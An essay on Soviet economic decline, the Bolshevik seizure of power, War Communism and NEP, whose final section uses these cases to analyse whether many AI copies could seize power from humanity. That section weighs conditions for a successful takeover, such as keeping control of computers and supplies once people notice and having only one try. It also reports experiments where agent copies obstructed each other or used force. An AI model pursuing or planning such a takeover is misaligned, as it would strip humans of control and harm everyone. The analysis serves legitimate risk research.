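Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, supported Weitzman with data up to 1987. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. They argued that extensive growth alone couldn't explain this, because Japan and South Korea had relied on it just as much. They attributed the decline to a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which they estimated at 0.37, and found that productivity had grown steadily at about 1.1 percent a year.

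Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in their method. It let the rate of technical progress differ between decades, but made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed. Suppose technology improves by 2 points a year in the 1950s and 1 point a year afterwards. By 1961 it should have gained 21 points. Their method applied the new rate to all eleven years, which gives a gain of only 11 points, down from 20 in 1960. No such drop occurred, so the method pushed the estimated rates for all decades towards the same value.

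*Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul 2017, slides) gives the corrected results. The elasticity of substitution rises to 0.75, and technical progress falls from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 percent in the 1960s, 0.61 percent in the 1970s and −0.14 percent in the 1980s. With an elasticity of 0.75, the three doublings in the CES example would bring gains of 39, 33 and 28 percent, so diminishing returns would be a much smaller problem.

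In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted Beare's criticism but again found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul estimates the elasticity at 0.37 or 0.69, depending on whose output and labour data are used. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare's view is that the data show technical progress slowing but provide almost no information about the elasticity.

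A very low elasticity also implies that the return on capital was much higher in the early years than later. In the CES example, one more unit of capital adds about forty times as much output at the start as it does after three doublings. Harrison thinks the Soviet estimates similarly imply an implausible return on capital in the decades before 1964.

### Workers, inventions and weapons

Factories had trouble finding workers. Unfilled vacancies on the first shift rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital went unused for lack of labour. The system caused part of this shortage. Ministries didn't close outdated plants, and managers kept surplus workers in reserve in case a target became hard to meet. Soft budgets had put idle villagers to work in the 1930s, but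 they later let factories hoard workers whom other factories needed.

Many economists put more weight on weak innovation. Research institutes worked separately from factories and often designed things that factories couldn't use. Installing a new process interrupted production, which could cost a manager the bonus for meeting the target. *New Russian Economic History*, a survey by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2022), also traces the slowdown to the command economy's inability to give individuals incentives.

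Easterly and Fischer object that these arrangements were decades old by 1970 and so can't easily explain a sudden drop. This objection isn't decisive, because an old weakness would have mattered more once the movement of workers from farms to factories slowed. While millions of people were making that move, output per worker could rise even if neither farms nor factories improved their methods.

Defence spending rose from 12 percent of output in 1966–70 to 16 percent in 1981–85, by the CIA's revised estimates. If the extra 4 percent of output had been invested instead, and capital was worth three years' output, capital would have grown about 1.3 points a year faster and output about 0.4 points faster, a small part of the 3.2-point slowdown.

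Allen thinks defence did more harm by taking engineers and research away from civilian industry. The number of inventions that industry put into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, mostly on the civilian side. A machinery works that supplied the gas pipelines never managed to build a reliable 25-megawatt compressor, and the most successful large Soviet model used a converted jet engine from the aviation ministry. If this diversion caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it lowered economic growth by 2 percentage points a year.

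That is an upper limit, and the evidence conflicts. According to a passage quoted on the blog Nintil, Easterly and Fischer found that civilian research rose substantially between 1959 and 1984. Spending could have risen while useful results fell, especially if the best people went to the military. But Easterly and Fischer found only some evidence that defence contributed modestly to the decline.

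### Old steelworks and Siberian mines

Allen believes that factories mostly carried out their plans in the 1970s, but that the plans were bad. In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union built eight large steelworks on new sites, much as Japan was doing, and productivity rose. Planners then put more of the money into rebuilding old works on cramped sites, where new capacity cost 55 percent more. Rebuilding was supposed to save labour, but rebuilt plants in Russia increased their workforces by 18 percent in the early 1970s. Between 1975 and 1985 the iron and steel industry's capital stock grew by 55 percent and its output by 10 percent.

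Mining had a different problem. The best deposits in the European part of the country were running out, and leaders who wanted self-sufficiency turned to Siberia, where everything cost more. In coal mining, capital grew by 62 percent between 1975 and 1985, employment by a quarter and output by 4 percent. The oil industry's capital stock more than doubled, and its productivity fell by about a fifth.

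Japan had little ore or fuel and bought both wherever they were cheapest. The Soviet Union could also have imported more, or used less. In 1988 it used energy equivalent to 0.99 tonnes of oil for every 1,000 dollars of output, compared with 0.64 tonnes in Canada, which also has a cold climate. Planners had wanted to save energy since the 1970s, but most farms, homes and factories had no energy meters.

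On this view the low elasticity is an illusion. Economists who estimate it assume that producers choose their inputs sensibly, so if a ministry wastes a billion roubles on a bad site, they count the money as capital that failed to replace workers. The differences between industries support Allen. Power stations also added capital quickly, yet their productivity kept rising, which would be surprising if Soviet machines everywhere were poor substitutes for labour. But he probably blames too much on planning mistakes. Ore gets harder to reach under any economic system, and his productivity figures for oil ignore the steep rise in world prices, which made expensive Siberian oil more worthwhile to extract.

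### What the figures can't separate

In the last row of the CES table, capital doubles, labour stays the same and output rises by 5 percent. A historian who saw only those three numbers could explain them in at least three ways:

- Machines replace workers poorly, with an elasticity of 0.4.
- The elasticity is 1, but productivity fell by 26 percent.
- The elasticity is 1 and productivity didn't change, but about 90 percent of the new capital was useless.

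National totals for output, capital and labour aren't enough to determine which explanation of the slowdown is right, and the Soviet totals are uncertain. More detailed evidence helps somewhat. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, separates the efficiency of labour from that of capital and finds that labour efficiency kept rising for most of the postwar period. Capital efficiency fell, mainly because of buildings and other structures. Kukić suggests that labour shortages and poor investment policy left many of these unfinished and idle. If so, the labour shortages and investment mistakes were parts of the same problem, but this link is still a hypothesis.

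There is strong evidence that new capital yielded less and less. Evidence from particular industries directly supports labour shortages and bad investment as causes of the slowdown. It is much less certain how much weak innovation and defence contributed, and nobody has shown that a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is needed to explain the slowdown.

### Trying to order efficiency

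Soviet leaders knew by the mid-1960s that they needed intensive growth, which comes from using labor and capital more productively. In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, began a reform that judged factories more by sales and profits and less by gross output. But officials still fixed tens of thousands of prices, many based on costs from years earlier, so managers dropped useful products that were priced too low. Planners went back to giving detailed orders, and by the early 1970s the government had quietly abandoned the reform.

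An experiment at the Shchekino chemical works shows how hard it was to reward efficiency. From 1967 planners let the works cut its staff and share the saved wages among those who stayed. Within three years it had about 15 percent fewer workers and more than twice the output per worker. Then ministers and planners changed the rules and took back the savings, while expecting the works to keep up its new pace. Bonuses disappeared, workers left, and by the early 1980s the plant was reportedly failing. Officially, 11,000 enterprises had adopted the method by then, but Harrison thinks almost none practised it.

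Soviet leaders could decide to build a steelworks and send it cement, machines and workers. They could repeat this for decades while they had spare labour and good ore, and the economy grew. Getting more out of an existing plant required its managers and workers to find improvements and reveal them, but at Shchekino those who did so ended up worse off. Concentrating inputs therefore did not by itself produce new methods across thousands of industries.

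## The Bolsheviks: taking power, War Communism and the New Economic Policy

In October 1917 the Bolsheviks, the party that later built the Soviet command economy, overthrew the government in the Russian capital, Petrograd (now St Petersburg). Led by Vladimir Lenin, they took the city in about two days with very little bloodshed. Over the next two years Russian output per head fell by almost half, yet the Bolsheviks kept power and were winning a civil war. This suggests that taking power and running an economy demand different abilities. But the economy was already in trouble before October, and many other seizures of power in those years failed.

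### October 1917

Food shortages in the cities set off the protests that ended the monarchy in February 1917. The Provisional Government that followed never fully controlled the army. The Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers, told the soldiers to obey the government only when its orders didn't contradict the Soviet's own. In August the army's commander, General Lavr Kornilov, sent troops towards the capital. Railway workers held up the troop trains, and the prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, had to rely on armed workers, many of them Bolsheviks, to defend the city. The Bolsheviks won a majority in the Soviet in September.

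In October the government planned to send much of the Petrograd garrison to the front, but few of the soldiers wanted to go. The Soviet set up a Military Revolutionary Committee, officially to defend the city, and the Bolsheviks ran it. On 22 October (4 November in the modern calendar) the committee told the garrison to ignore any order it hadn't approved. The next day it won over the troops at the main fortress, which gave it access to a large arsenal.

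Kerensky tried to close the Bolshevik newspapers on 24 October. That night and the next morning, armed workers, soldiers and sailors occupied bridges, railway stations, the telephone exchange and the State Bank. Kerensky left to look for loyal troops. His ministers waited in the Winter Palace with a few thousand defenders at most. Many of the defenders had drifted away by the time the attackers arrested the ministers early on 26 October. Leon Trotsky, who directed the operation, later estimated that no more than 25,000 to 30,000 people took part. The garrison had well over 150,000 soldiers, most of whom stayed in their barracks.

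### What the other soldiers will do

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the outcome of a military coup depends less on material strength than on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, often by seizing the radio station and announcing that they have already won.

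In an invented example, a commander gains 2 by backing the winner and loses 18 by backing the loser. The commander also likes the government, which makes staying loyal worth an extra 4. If the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, joining it is worth 2*p* − 18(1 − *p*), and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − *p*) − 18*p* + 4. The commander joins if *p* is above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a commander who doesn't like the government. Liking the government makes little difference in this example because being on the losing side is so dangerous.

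One of Singh's cases is the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they had far more force than their opponents. But they let news of Boris Yeltsin's defiance spread, officers began to doubt that other units would obey, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Petrograd fits Singh's argument fairly well. The committee had shown publicly that regiments were taking its orders, so a unit that fought for Kerensky could expect to fight almost alone. But the soldiers also wanted him gone because they feared being sent to the front. We can't tell from the events in Petrograd how much each of these mattered.

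### Seizures that failed

October is famous because it worked. Several other groups tried to take power in the same years.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Petrograd, July 1917 | Armed crowds demand a Soviet government; Bolshevik leaders hesitate and loyal troops arrive |
| Petrograd, August 1917 | Kornilov's troops never reach the city |
| Berlin, January 1919 | The government's troops and volunteers crush a communist rising |
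| Budapest, March 1919 | Communists take office without a fight but fall after 133 days |
| Berlin, March 1920 | Right-wing troops take the capital; the coup collapses within days |
| Tallinn, December 1924 | About 300 communists attack and lose within hours |

The Kapp Putsch, the Berlin coup of 1920, is the case hardest to reconcile with a separation between taking power and governing. It shows that new rulers need some people to keep working within days of the seizure. Its leaders held the capital, but senior officials refused to work for them and a general strike shut the city down. The Bolsheviks also faced a strike by officials, including State Bank staff, but they broke it by force and had the support of many workers, which the Berlin plotters lacked.

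Estimating how often coups succeed takes more than a handful of cases. Powell and Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), count 457 coup attempts, of which 227, about half, succeeded. Singh finds that about two-thirds of attempts by top commanders succeeded, compared with less than a third of those from the lower ranks. These rates probably overstate a plot's chances, because they leave out plots that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned. They also apply mainly to people inside the state, whereas the Bolsheviks were a civilian party with followers in the army.

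Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. By that standard the Bolsheviks had succeeded by early November 1917, before they governed much beyond a few cities.

### From the capital to the country

In Moscow the fighting lasted about a week and killed hundreds of people. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the November elections for a national assembly, and in January 1918 they closed the assembly after one day. That March they made peace with Germany by giving up huge territories, including Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. The treaty led Russia's former allies to send troops. By the end of 1918 anti-Bolshevik armies, known as the Whites, held much of the south and east.

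The Bolsheviks took about three years to win the civil war. They needed conscripts, trains and food, which they could not get by seizing key buildings such as telephone exchanges. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, think they won more through their enemies' moral and material weaknesses than through their own strengths. The Whites often brought landlords back with them and punished peasants who had taken land. Many peasants disliked the Bolsheviks but feared the landlords' return more.

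### War Communism step by step

Bolshevik economic policy during these years became known as War Communism only afterwards. It began with the seizure of property. The Bolsheviks took over the banks because they wrongly believed that the ledgers would contain all the information needed to run the economy and that the vaults held wealth they could spend at once.

The state then took over whole industries. Cliff, a Trotskyist historian, dates the first such takeover, of the sugar industry, to May 1918. Oil and the largest works in mining, metals, textiles and several other industries followed in June. A census in August 1920 counted over 37,000 nationalized enterprises, many of them apparently windmills. By that November, nationalization extended to workshops with one or two workers.

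Central boards called *glavki*, one for each main class of product, told factories what to deliver and what supplies they would receive. A separate commission shared out scarce goods among the boards and drew up some early material balances. But the boards' aims often conflicted, and no single plan covered the whole economy.

Officials gave the most urgent tasks "shock" status, which gave them first claim on materials, fuel and rations. A military-style campaign to revive the railways had some success in 1920. But rushing supplies to one bottleneck created shortages elsewhere, so other tasks then needed shock status too. The status became less useful as more tasks received it, as later happened with American A-1 ratings.

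Grain was the greatest problem. From the summer of 1918 armed detachments took it from the villages. In 1919 the government gave each region a compulsory quota, meant to take all the grain peasants didn't need for food and seed. It paid very little, in money that bought almost nothing, so this was close to confiscation. State grain collections rose from about 0.5 million tonnes in 1917–18 to 1.8 million in 1918–19. Officials constantly overestimated how much grain the villages had, and when they failed to find it they accused peasants of hoarding.

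The state banned private trade and rationed food in the towns. It gave smaller rations, or none, to people it classed as bourgeois. Nobody could live on the official rations. According to the Bolshevik economist Lev Kritsman, only 19 percent of the food in provincial capitals came through official channels in January 1919, and 29 percent in April 1920. The rest came mostly from an illegal market that the police never managed to close. In September 1918 the government briefly let travellers bring sacks of food into Petrograd and Moscow, and these travellers supplied four times as much as the official network.

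Money became almost useless. In July 1921 prices were about 80,000 times their 1913 level. Factories paid workers partly in their own products, which the workers bartered for food.

### How far output fell

*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates Russia's national income for these years. The table uses its figures for the territory that became the Soviet Union, so changes in who controlled each region don't directly affect them.

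| 1913 = 100 | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Transport | All output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 21 | 50 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 27 | 43 |
| 1920 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 42 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 21 | 38 |
| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 27 | 44 |
| 1924/25 | 99 | 63 | 63 | 84 |
| 1926/27 | 106 | 101 | 99 | 102 |

City people left for the villages, where there was at least some food. Petrograd's population fell from about 2.5 million in 1917 to around 700,000 in 1920, and Moscow's fell by about half. The number of industrial workers, in whose name the Bolsheviks ruled, dropped from 2.6 million to 1.2 million over the same years.

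In the spring of 1919 the average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, about half the prewar level. Drought struck in 1921, after several poor harvests had used up the villages' reserves. More than five million people may have died of hunger and disease. Markevich and Harrison estimate that there were 13 million more deaths than normal between 1914 and 1923, and that only an eighth of these were deaths of soldiers in the First World War.

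They blame Bolshevik policy more than the fighting for the economic collapse. Half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest battles, and the collapse was worst in the sectors that the state nationalized early. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants reduced their sowing by 12 percent even in provinces without fighting, compared with a fifth in provinces with it.

The evidence from farming is stronger than that from industry. The data for 1918 are the worst of the period, and the main nationalization decree came only at the end of June. Large-scale industry and transport had also grown or held up during the First World War because of military demand, so they would have shrunk when Russia left the war, whoever owned them. The provinces without fighting give a better comparison, although they too lost trade with other regions and men to the armies.

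### Supplying the Red Army

The Red Army grew while almost everything else shrank. By 1920 it accounted for over a tenth of national income, not counting its weapons and supplies. Industry, at 17 percent of its prewar level, could hardly have equipped such an army from scratch.

Both sides in the civil war looted the large stocks of weapons the old army had left behind, and captured weapons from each other. Much of the recorded war production was repair. Factories supplied 1.1 million rifles in 1919, as many as in 1917, but Harrison and Markevich think more than half were repaired. The factories produced 6,270 machine guns, just over half the 1917 figure, and less than a third as many cartridges as in 1917.

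The Bolsheviks could therefore win by controlling just the stocks, the railways between the fronts, and enough grain for the soldiers. A council for defence, created in November 1918, could claim supplies from any industry. Supplying the Red Army was a priority project, and it succeeded, but it caused enormous hardship for everyone else. It was easier than supplying the army of 1942, since the Whites had little industry and fought with much the same leftover weapons as the Reds.

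### Revolt and retreat

By early 1920 the Whites were retreating everywhere. Trotsky says, and Cliff repeats, that in February he proposed replacing grain requisitioning with a levy in proportion to output. The Party's central committee rejected the proposal by eleven votes to four. In December the government even tried to direct sowing on some twenty million peasant holdings.

Peasants revolted in many provinces, most seriously in Tambov, south-east of Moscow. On 28 February 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, the naval base outside Petrograd, also revolted. The army crushed both revolts, but in March Lenin persuaded the Party to replace requisitioning with a tax in kind, paid in farm produce. The state lowered the amount of grain peasants had to deliver from 6.9 million tonnes to 3.9 million.

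The change in incentives mattered as much as the lower total. Suppose a family needs 70 sacks of grain a year, and the state either takes everything above that or sets a tax of 15 sacks in advance.

| Harvest | Family keeps under requisitioning | Family keeps under the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 70 sacks | 70 | 55 |
| 100 sacks | 70 | 85 |
| 120 sacks | 70 | 105 |

Under requisitioning the family gains nothing by growing more than 70 sacks unless it can hide the rest, while under the tax it keeps every extra sack. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had needed most of the garrison to do nothing for two days. Now they needed millions of families to choose every spring to grow more than they ate, which armed detachments couldn't make them do.

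Extra grain was worth little to a family that couldn't sell it, so the government also had to legalize trade. At first it hoped to limit private trade to local markets, but the trade soon spread far beyond them. The government also leased out small factories and let people open new ones, but it kept the banks, foreign trade and large industry. This mixture became known as the New Economic Policy, or NEP. The Bolsheviks kept all their political power. They banned organized factions within their own party and soon suppressed the remaining opposition parties.

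Recovery began in 1922, too late for the victims of the 1921 famine, and was fast at first. Most sectors returned to their 1913 output in 1925 according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, or a year or so later according to Markevich and Harrison. In 1928, income per head was still about 3 percent below its 1913 level.

The NEP was only partly responsible for the recovery. The fighting had ended, the weather had improved, and factories could grow quickly by putting idle machines back to work. But peace alone wasn't enough. Large-scale industry grew slightly in 1920 and then shrank again in 1921, and farm output kept falling until the peasants had a reason to sow. Farming and small trade revived largely because the Bolsheviks let other people run them.

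### Emergency or doctrine?

If War Communism was only an emergency measure, the collapse is weak evidence of how well the Bolsheviks could have run an economy in peacetime. Lenin said in 1921 that want, ruin and war had forced it on them. The British economist Maurice Dobb later agreed, calling it an improvisation. *War Communism*, an article in the journal *Slavic Review*, traces the popularity of this view among Western scholars mainly to Dobb and the historian E. H. Carr, and notes that it closely resembles the official line under Stalin.

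Some evidence supports this. Other governments at war also tried to control food, and the Bolsheviks nationalized little industry in their first months. Cliff cites an estimate that 70 percent of nationalizations in this period happened because owners had refused to accept workers' control or had abandoned their firms. But the owners were reacting to a revolution that had already begun confiscating property, so Bolshevik policy partly caused their flight.

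On the other reading, the Bolsheviks were putting Marxist doctrine into practice by abolishing markets and private ownership. Harrison and Markevich point out that in the spring of 1918, when Lenin thought the civil war was already over, he recommended much the same policies for peacetime. The Bolsheviks also tightened these policies during 1920, as the danger from the Whites receded. The war with Poland, which lasted until October, explains some of the tightening, but it hardly explains the late November decree that nationalized tiny workshops the state had no means of running.

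Alec Nove, whose view Harrison and Markevich endorse, thought that ideas and circumstances had reinforced each other. The Bolsheviks disagreed among themselves, and the crisis favoured those with the most extreme views. This explanation fits the early years well, when almost any government would have struggled to feed the cities. By late 1920 the emergency was fading, yet the leaders chose to extend a system that had already failed to feed the cities.

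## Would an AI seizure of power resemble a priority project?

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in two days and then couldn't feed it. An argument in the debate on AI risk relies on the same gap between seizing power and running an economy. It is a reply to people who expect a large population of AI systems to fail for the reasons Soviet planners failed, such as scattered knowledge and badly chosen targets. Its steps are:

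1. Command can reach a narrow goal under certain conditions, even where it fails at broad provision.
2. A seizure of power by many AI copies would meet those conditions.
3. Evidence that planning fails at broad provision therefore gives little reassurance that such a seizure would fail.

AI copies, meaning many running instances of one or a few models, would resemble a command economy if instructions rather than prices determined what each copy worked on.

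The conclusion removes only one reason for confidence that an AI seizure of power would fail, and it doesn't address whether AI systems would attempt one. Showing that a seizure differs from a priority project wouldn't restore that confidence, because a seizure could succeed in some other way, as the Bolsheviks' did in October 1917 without a command economy. The Soviet bomb supports the claim that command economies can achieve narrow goals, but the failed N-1 Moon rocket shows that their success depends on certain conditions. Most of the dispute is about whether AI copies would meet those conditions.

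### Three hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if none of them was much more intelligent than a person. He thinks sheer numbers could be enough, whereas earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a vastly superhuman system that invents decisive new technologies. Karnofsky sets aside motive and assumes that the systems work together to overthrow humanity.

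His estimate starts with a developer who trains the first human-level model in about 2036, using 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run a copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers could quickly reach billions.

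These inputs come from a forecast that could be off by a factor of ten or more. If each copy needs ten times as much computing power, the total falls to 30 million. One reader pointed out that a developer who rents computers might have spent nearly the whole budget on training. If only 1 percent as much were left to run copies, the developer could afford 3 million. Karnofsky replied that investors would readily pay as much again once the model had proved valuable, which seems likely.

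### Could anyone manage them?

A critique of this scenario, also from 2022, doubts that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year or so. For example, a manager at a commodity-trading firm who was given 100, 1,000 or a million new staff would need job descriptions and a hierarchy before the staff could do anything useful. A thousand robot labourers in a mine might be fairly easy to direct, but a thousand office workers have to do things in the right order without getting in each other's way. The new workers' inventions would also need factories, trials and regulators' approval before they earned much.

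The critic mentions several ways around the problem: research may divide neatly into separate tasks, companies could learn from managing weaker systems first, and more capable AI systems could supervise the rest.

Planners had the same difficulty with varied work. That difficulty weakens the idea that the copies would quickly grow rich more than the idea that they could seize power. The critic accepts that a takeover is plausible and doesn't think it would require so many copies.

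### How well AI teams work together

In 2022 neither side had much evidence about how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, would work in large groups. Researchers have since tested groups of up to about a thousand agents.

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours. The agents could run the original program and compare results, but couldn't see its code. Each agent chose its own tasks, announced them to the others and added the results to a shared version of the program.

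| Agents | Tests passed, document converter | Tests passed, average of five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 19.3% |
| 8 | – | 20.7% |
| 32 | – | 26.5% |
| 128 | 50.9% | 28.8% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | – |

For the document converter, each doubling of the team up to 128 agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points, and each doubling after that added 1.4. A thousand agents were clearly better than one, but nowhere near a thousand times better. Some agents took on specialised roles, such as integrating other agents' code, without being ordered to.

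Other developers have needed a hierarchy. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor first let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, and they avoided the hard tasks. Cursor then separated planners from workers, and hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in about a week. Zhan and colleagues had a newer model and better tools for sharing work than Cursor had, so a hierarchy may matter less than Cursor's experience suggests.

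The type of task matters more than the number of agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same total computing power. The best teams did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. A real population of AI copies could add computing power as it grew, so this comparison understates what large numbers could achieve.

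Teams of agents have also struggled when the product is hard to judge. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game. The games were bad whether the agents organised themselves, received set roles or answered to a "CEO". Agents running older models often failed to combine their work. Those running some newer models succeeded mainly by avoiding each other's files, and only one model's agents both shared files and combined most of their work.

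So far, AI teams have done best at work with separable parts and a clear test, which also suited Soviet planners. But Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes one study which found that interaction between agents helped most when they had to build and maintain a whole collection of technologies, and less when they sought a single record-setting object. The study used a simulated world, but it is a reason not to assume that AI groups will have the same strengths and weaknesses as Soviet planners.

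None of these experiments used anywhere near 300 million agents, which is about 300,000 times the largest team that Zhan and colleagues tested. Models are also improving quickly, so weaknesses found in 2026 may not last.

### One clear goal

The historical cases suggest five conditions that help a priority project: one clear goal, progress that someone can check, authority over inputs, a known method, and slack.

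"Take power" is a much less specific goal than "build a bomb that explodes" was. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, which would require different things. For example, a collapse would harm AI systems that still needed people to run power stations.

The strongest argument that AI copies would outperform Soviet organisations is that copies with the same aims would have no reason to hide spare capacity or fight over supplies, as Soviet managers and ministries did. In September 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a few companies might each run a million copies of one to three models, in which case about ten "minds" would make almost all the decisions.

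But copies of one model don't necessarily act on the same aims. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten copies of a model in a simple game, with instructions to maximise the group's earnings. Each copy held information that others needed and could share it without losing anything. Copies of OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 percent of the possible total, while copies of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent and copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. When the researchers made sharing automatic, o3 reached 95 percent, so it understood the rest of the game. These are 2025 models, and a small reward for sharing considerably improved the performance of the uncooperative ones.

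Instructions can also set copies of a model against each other. Anthropic had three copies of the same model translate a program into three different languages without telling them about one another, and they began to obstruct each other's work. Copies of Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, agreed on a truce in 98 percent of runs, but older models often settled the dispute by force or not at all. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also reports the opposite problem, in real incidents where agents cooperated without being asked.

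Even perfectly shared aims would remove much of the Soviet incentive problem but only part of the information problem, because knowledge would still be scattered among the agents. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the best choice was clear only if they combined what they knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) similarly finds that when one agent notices an ethical problem, its warning often doesn't reach the others.

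### Progress that someone can check

Copies of an AI could count computers, robots or money as easily as Soviet officials counted tanks. Control over people is much harder to measure in advance. The plotters who seized Berlin in 1920 learned only after taking the city that officials wouldn't work for them.

The agents that rebuilt the document converter could compare their version with the original at any time, but a group trying to seize power would have no original to check against. Its opponents would also have good reason to hide their strength and give false information, a problem that does not arise in studying uranium.

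The final result of a seizure of power would be easier to recognise, at least if humans could no longer reverse it. But a clear final test wasn't enough for the N-1 rocket, because its engineers also needed earlier tests that they didn't have.

### Authority over inputs

Soviet planners already held the state's authority, which is how Beria's committee could take a car factory for the atomic project. An AI trying to seize power would start without that authority. The computers, electricity and factories it relied on would belong to other people, who could stop supplying them.

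The best reply is that people might voluntarily hand over much of this control. Kokotajlo expects that companies with superintelligent AI would first use the ordinary human economy, paying millions of people to build things under the AI's direction. They would also convert car factories to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime. Competition between companies and between countries would push them to move fast.

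The 2022 critique also predicts that governments will be closely involved, partly because of the cost. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's annual output. If the price halved every two and a half to four years, they would still cost about 160 to 740 billion dollars in 2036. A government that paid for such a system would probably want it for military purposes and protect it from attack.

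AI systems could therefore have a great deal of practical control before any seizure began, but it would still depend on people's cooperation. Beria didn't have to worry that railway workers would stop serving him once they learned what he was building. AI copies would have to keep their supplies after people realised what was happening, or need very little from people by then.

### A known method

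The Soviet Union copied a bomb design that had already worked. An AI trying to take control of the whole world would have no such example to copy, although there are many precedents for taking over a single country. The Manhattan Project had no proven design either, but its scientists could test their ideas on materials that behaved the same way each time. Human opponents learn, and may respond differently if the AI tries the same move again.

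No one could rehearse a whole seizure of power, because so much of it depends on how people react to the real event. A project with a 60 percent chance of success on each try has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries (1 − 0.4³), even if it learns nothing from failure. The engineers of China's DF-2 missile could try again after a failure, but a usurper whose first failure alerts everyone might get only one try.

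A failed attempt isn't always the end, though. Bolshevik supporters failed in July 1917, but the party took power that October. Whether AI systems would get another chance would depend on how decisively people reacted to the first attempt, and governments that feared falling behind their rivals might be reluctant to give up the technology.

### Slack

Copies of an AI would be an unusually flexible workforce. Soviet planners could move a tailor to a steelworks, but they couldn't quickly turn the tailor into a metallurgist. A copy that knows both subjects needs only new instructions to switch from one job to the other.

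Computing power is less flexible. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies assumes that all the computing power used for training is available to run them, but any that people are using for other work isn't available. Extra copies also can't replace a missing electrical transformer or a damaged power line. They could help design a replacement, but someone or something still has to build and install it.

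Identical copies also offer little protection against their own mistakes. If 101 advisers each make a wrong decision 5 percent of the time, a majority of them will almost never be wrong if their errors are independent, but will be wrong 5 percent of the time if they all share the same blind spot. Anthropic saw how alike copies can be when 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their separate drafts the same name. Having a central agent check the work helps. Kim and colleagues measured errors multiplying about 17-fold in teams whose agents didn't check each other's work, but only about fourfold in teams with a central coordinator.

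### War, coup or weapons project?

Writers on AI takeover have mostly used political and military comparisons. Karnofsky compares it to a revolution or civil war, in which discontented people avoid isolated attacks that would fail and wait for a chance to win together. A reader objected that revolutions divide people whose interests differ, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have reason to unite against it. This is a fair point about motives, but rival governments might still distrust each other too much to act together.

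*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of September 1973 as its precedent for a sudden takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, but he could do little once the armed forces turned against him.

| | Weapons project | War | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of resources | The state assigns them | Each side's own economy and allies | Forces the plotters already command or can win over |
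| Active resistance | Usually little | Constant | Brief, if the coup succeeds |
| Chance to learn from failure | Good | Good but costly | Usually poor |
| Economic support needed | One well-supplied sector | Much of the economy | Little until afterwards |

A weapons project is the weakest match for the seizure itself, because nobody is trying to stop such a project from the inside. It may resemble some of the preparation, such as research or building robots.

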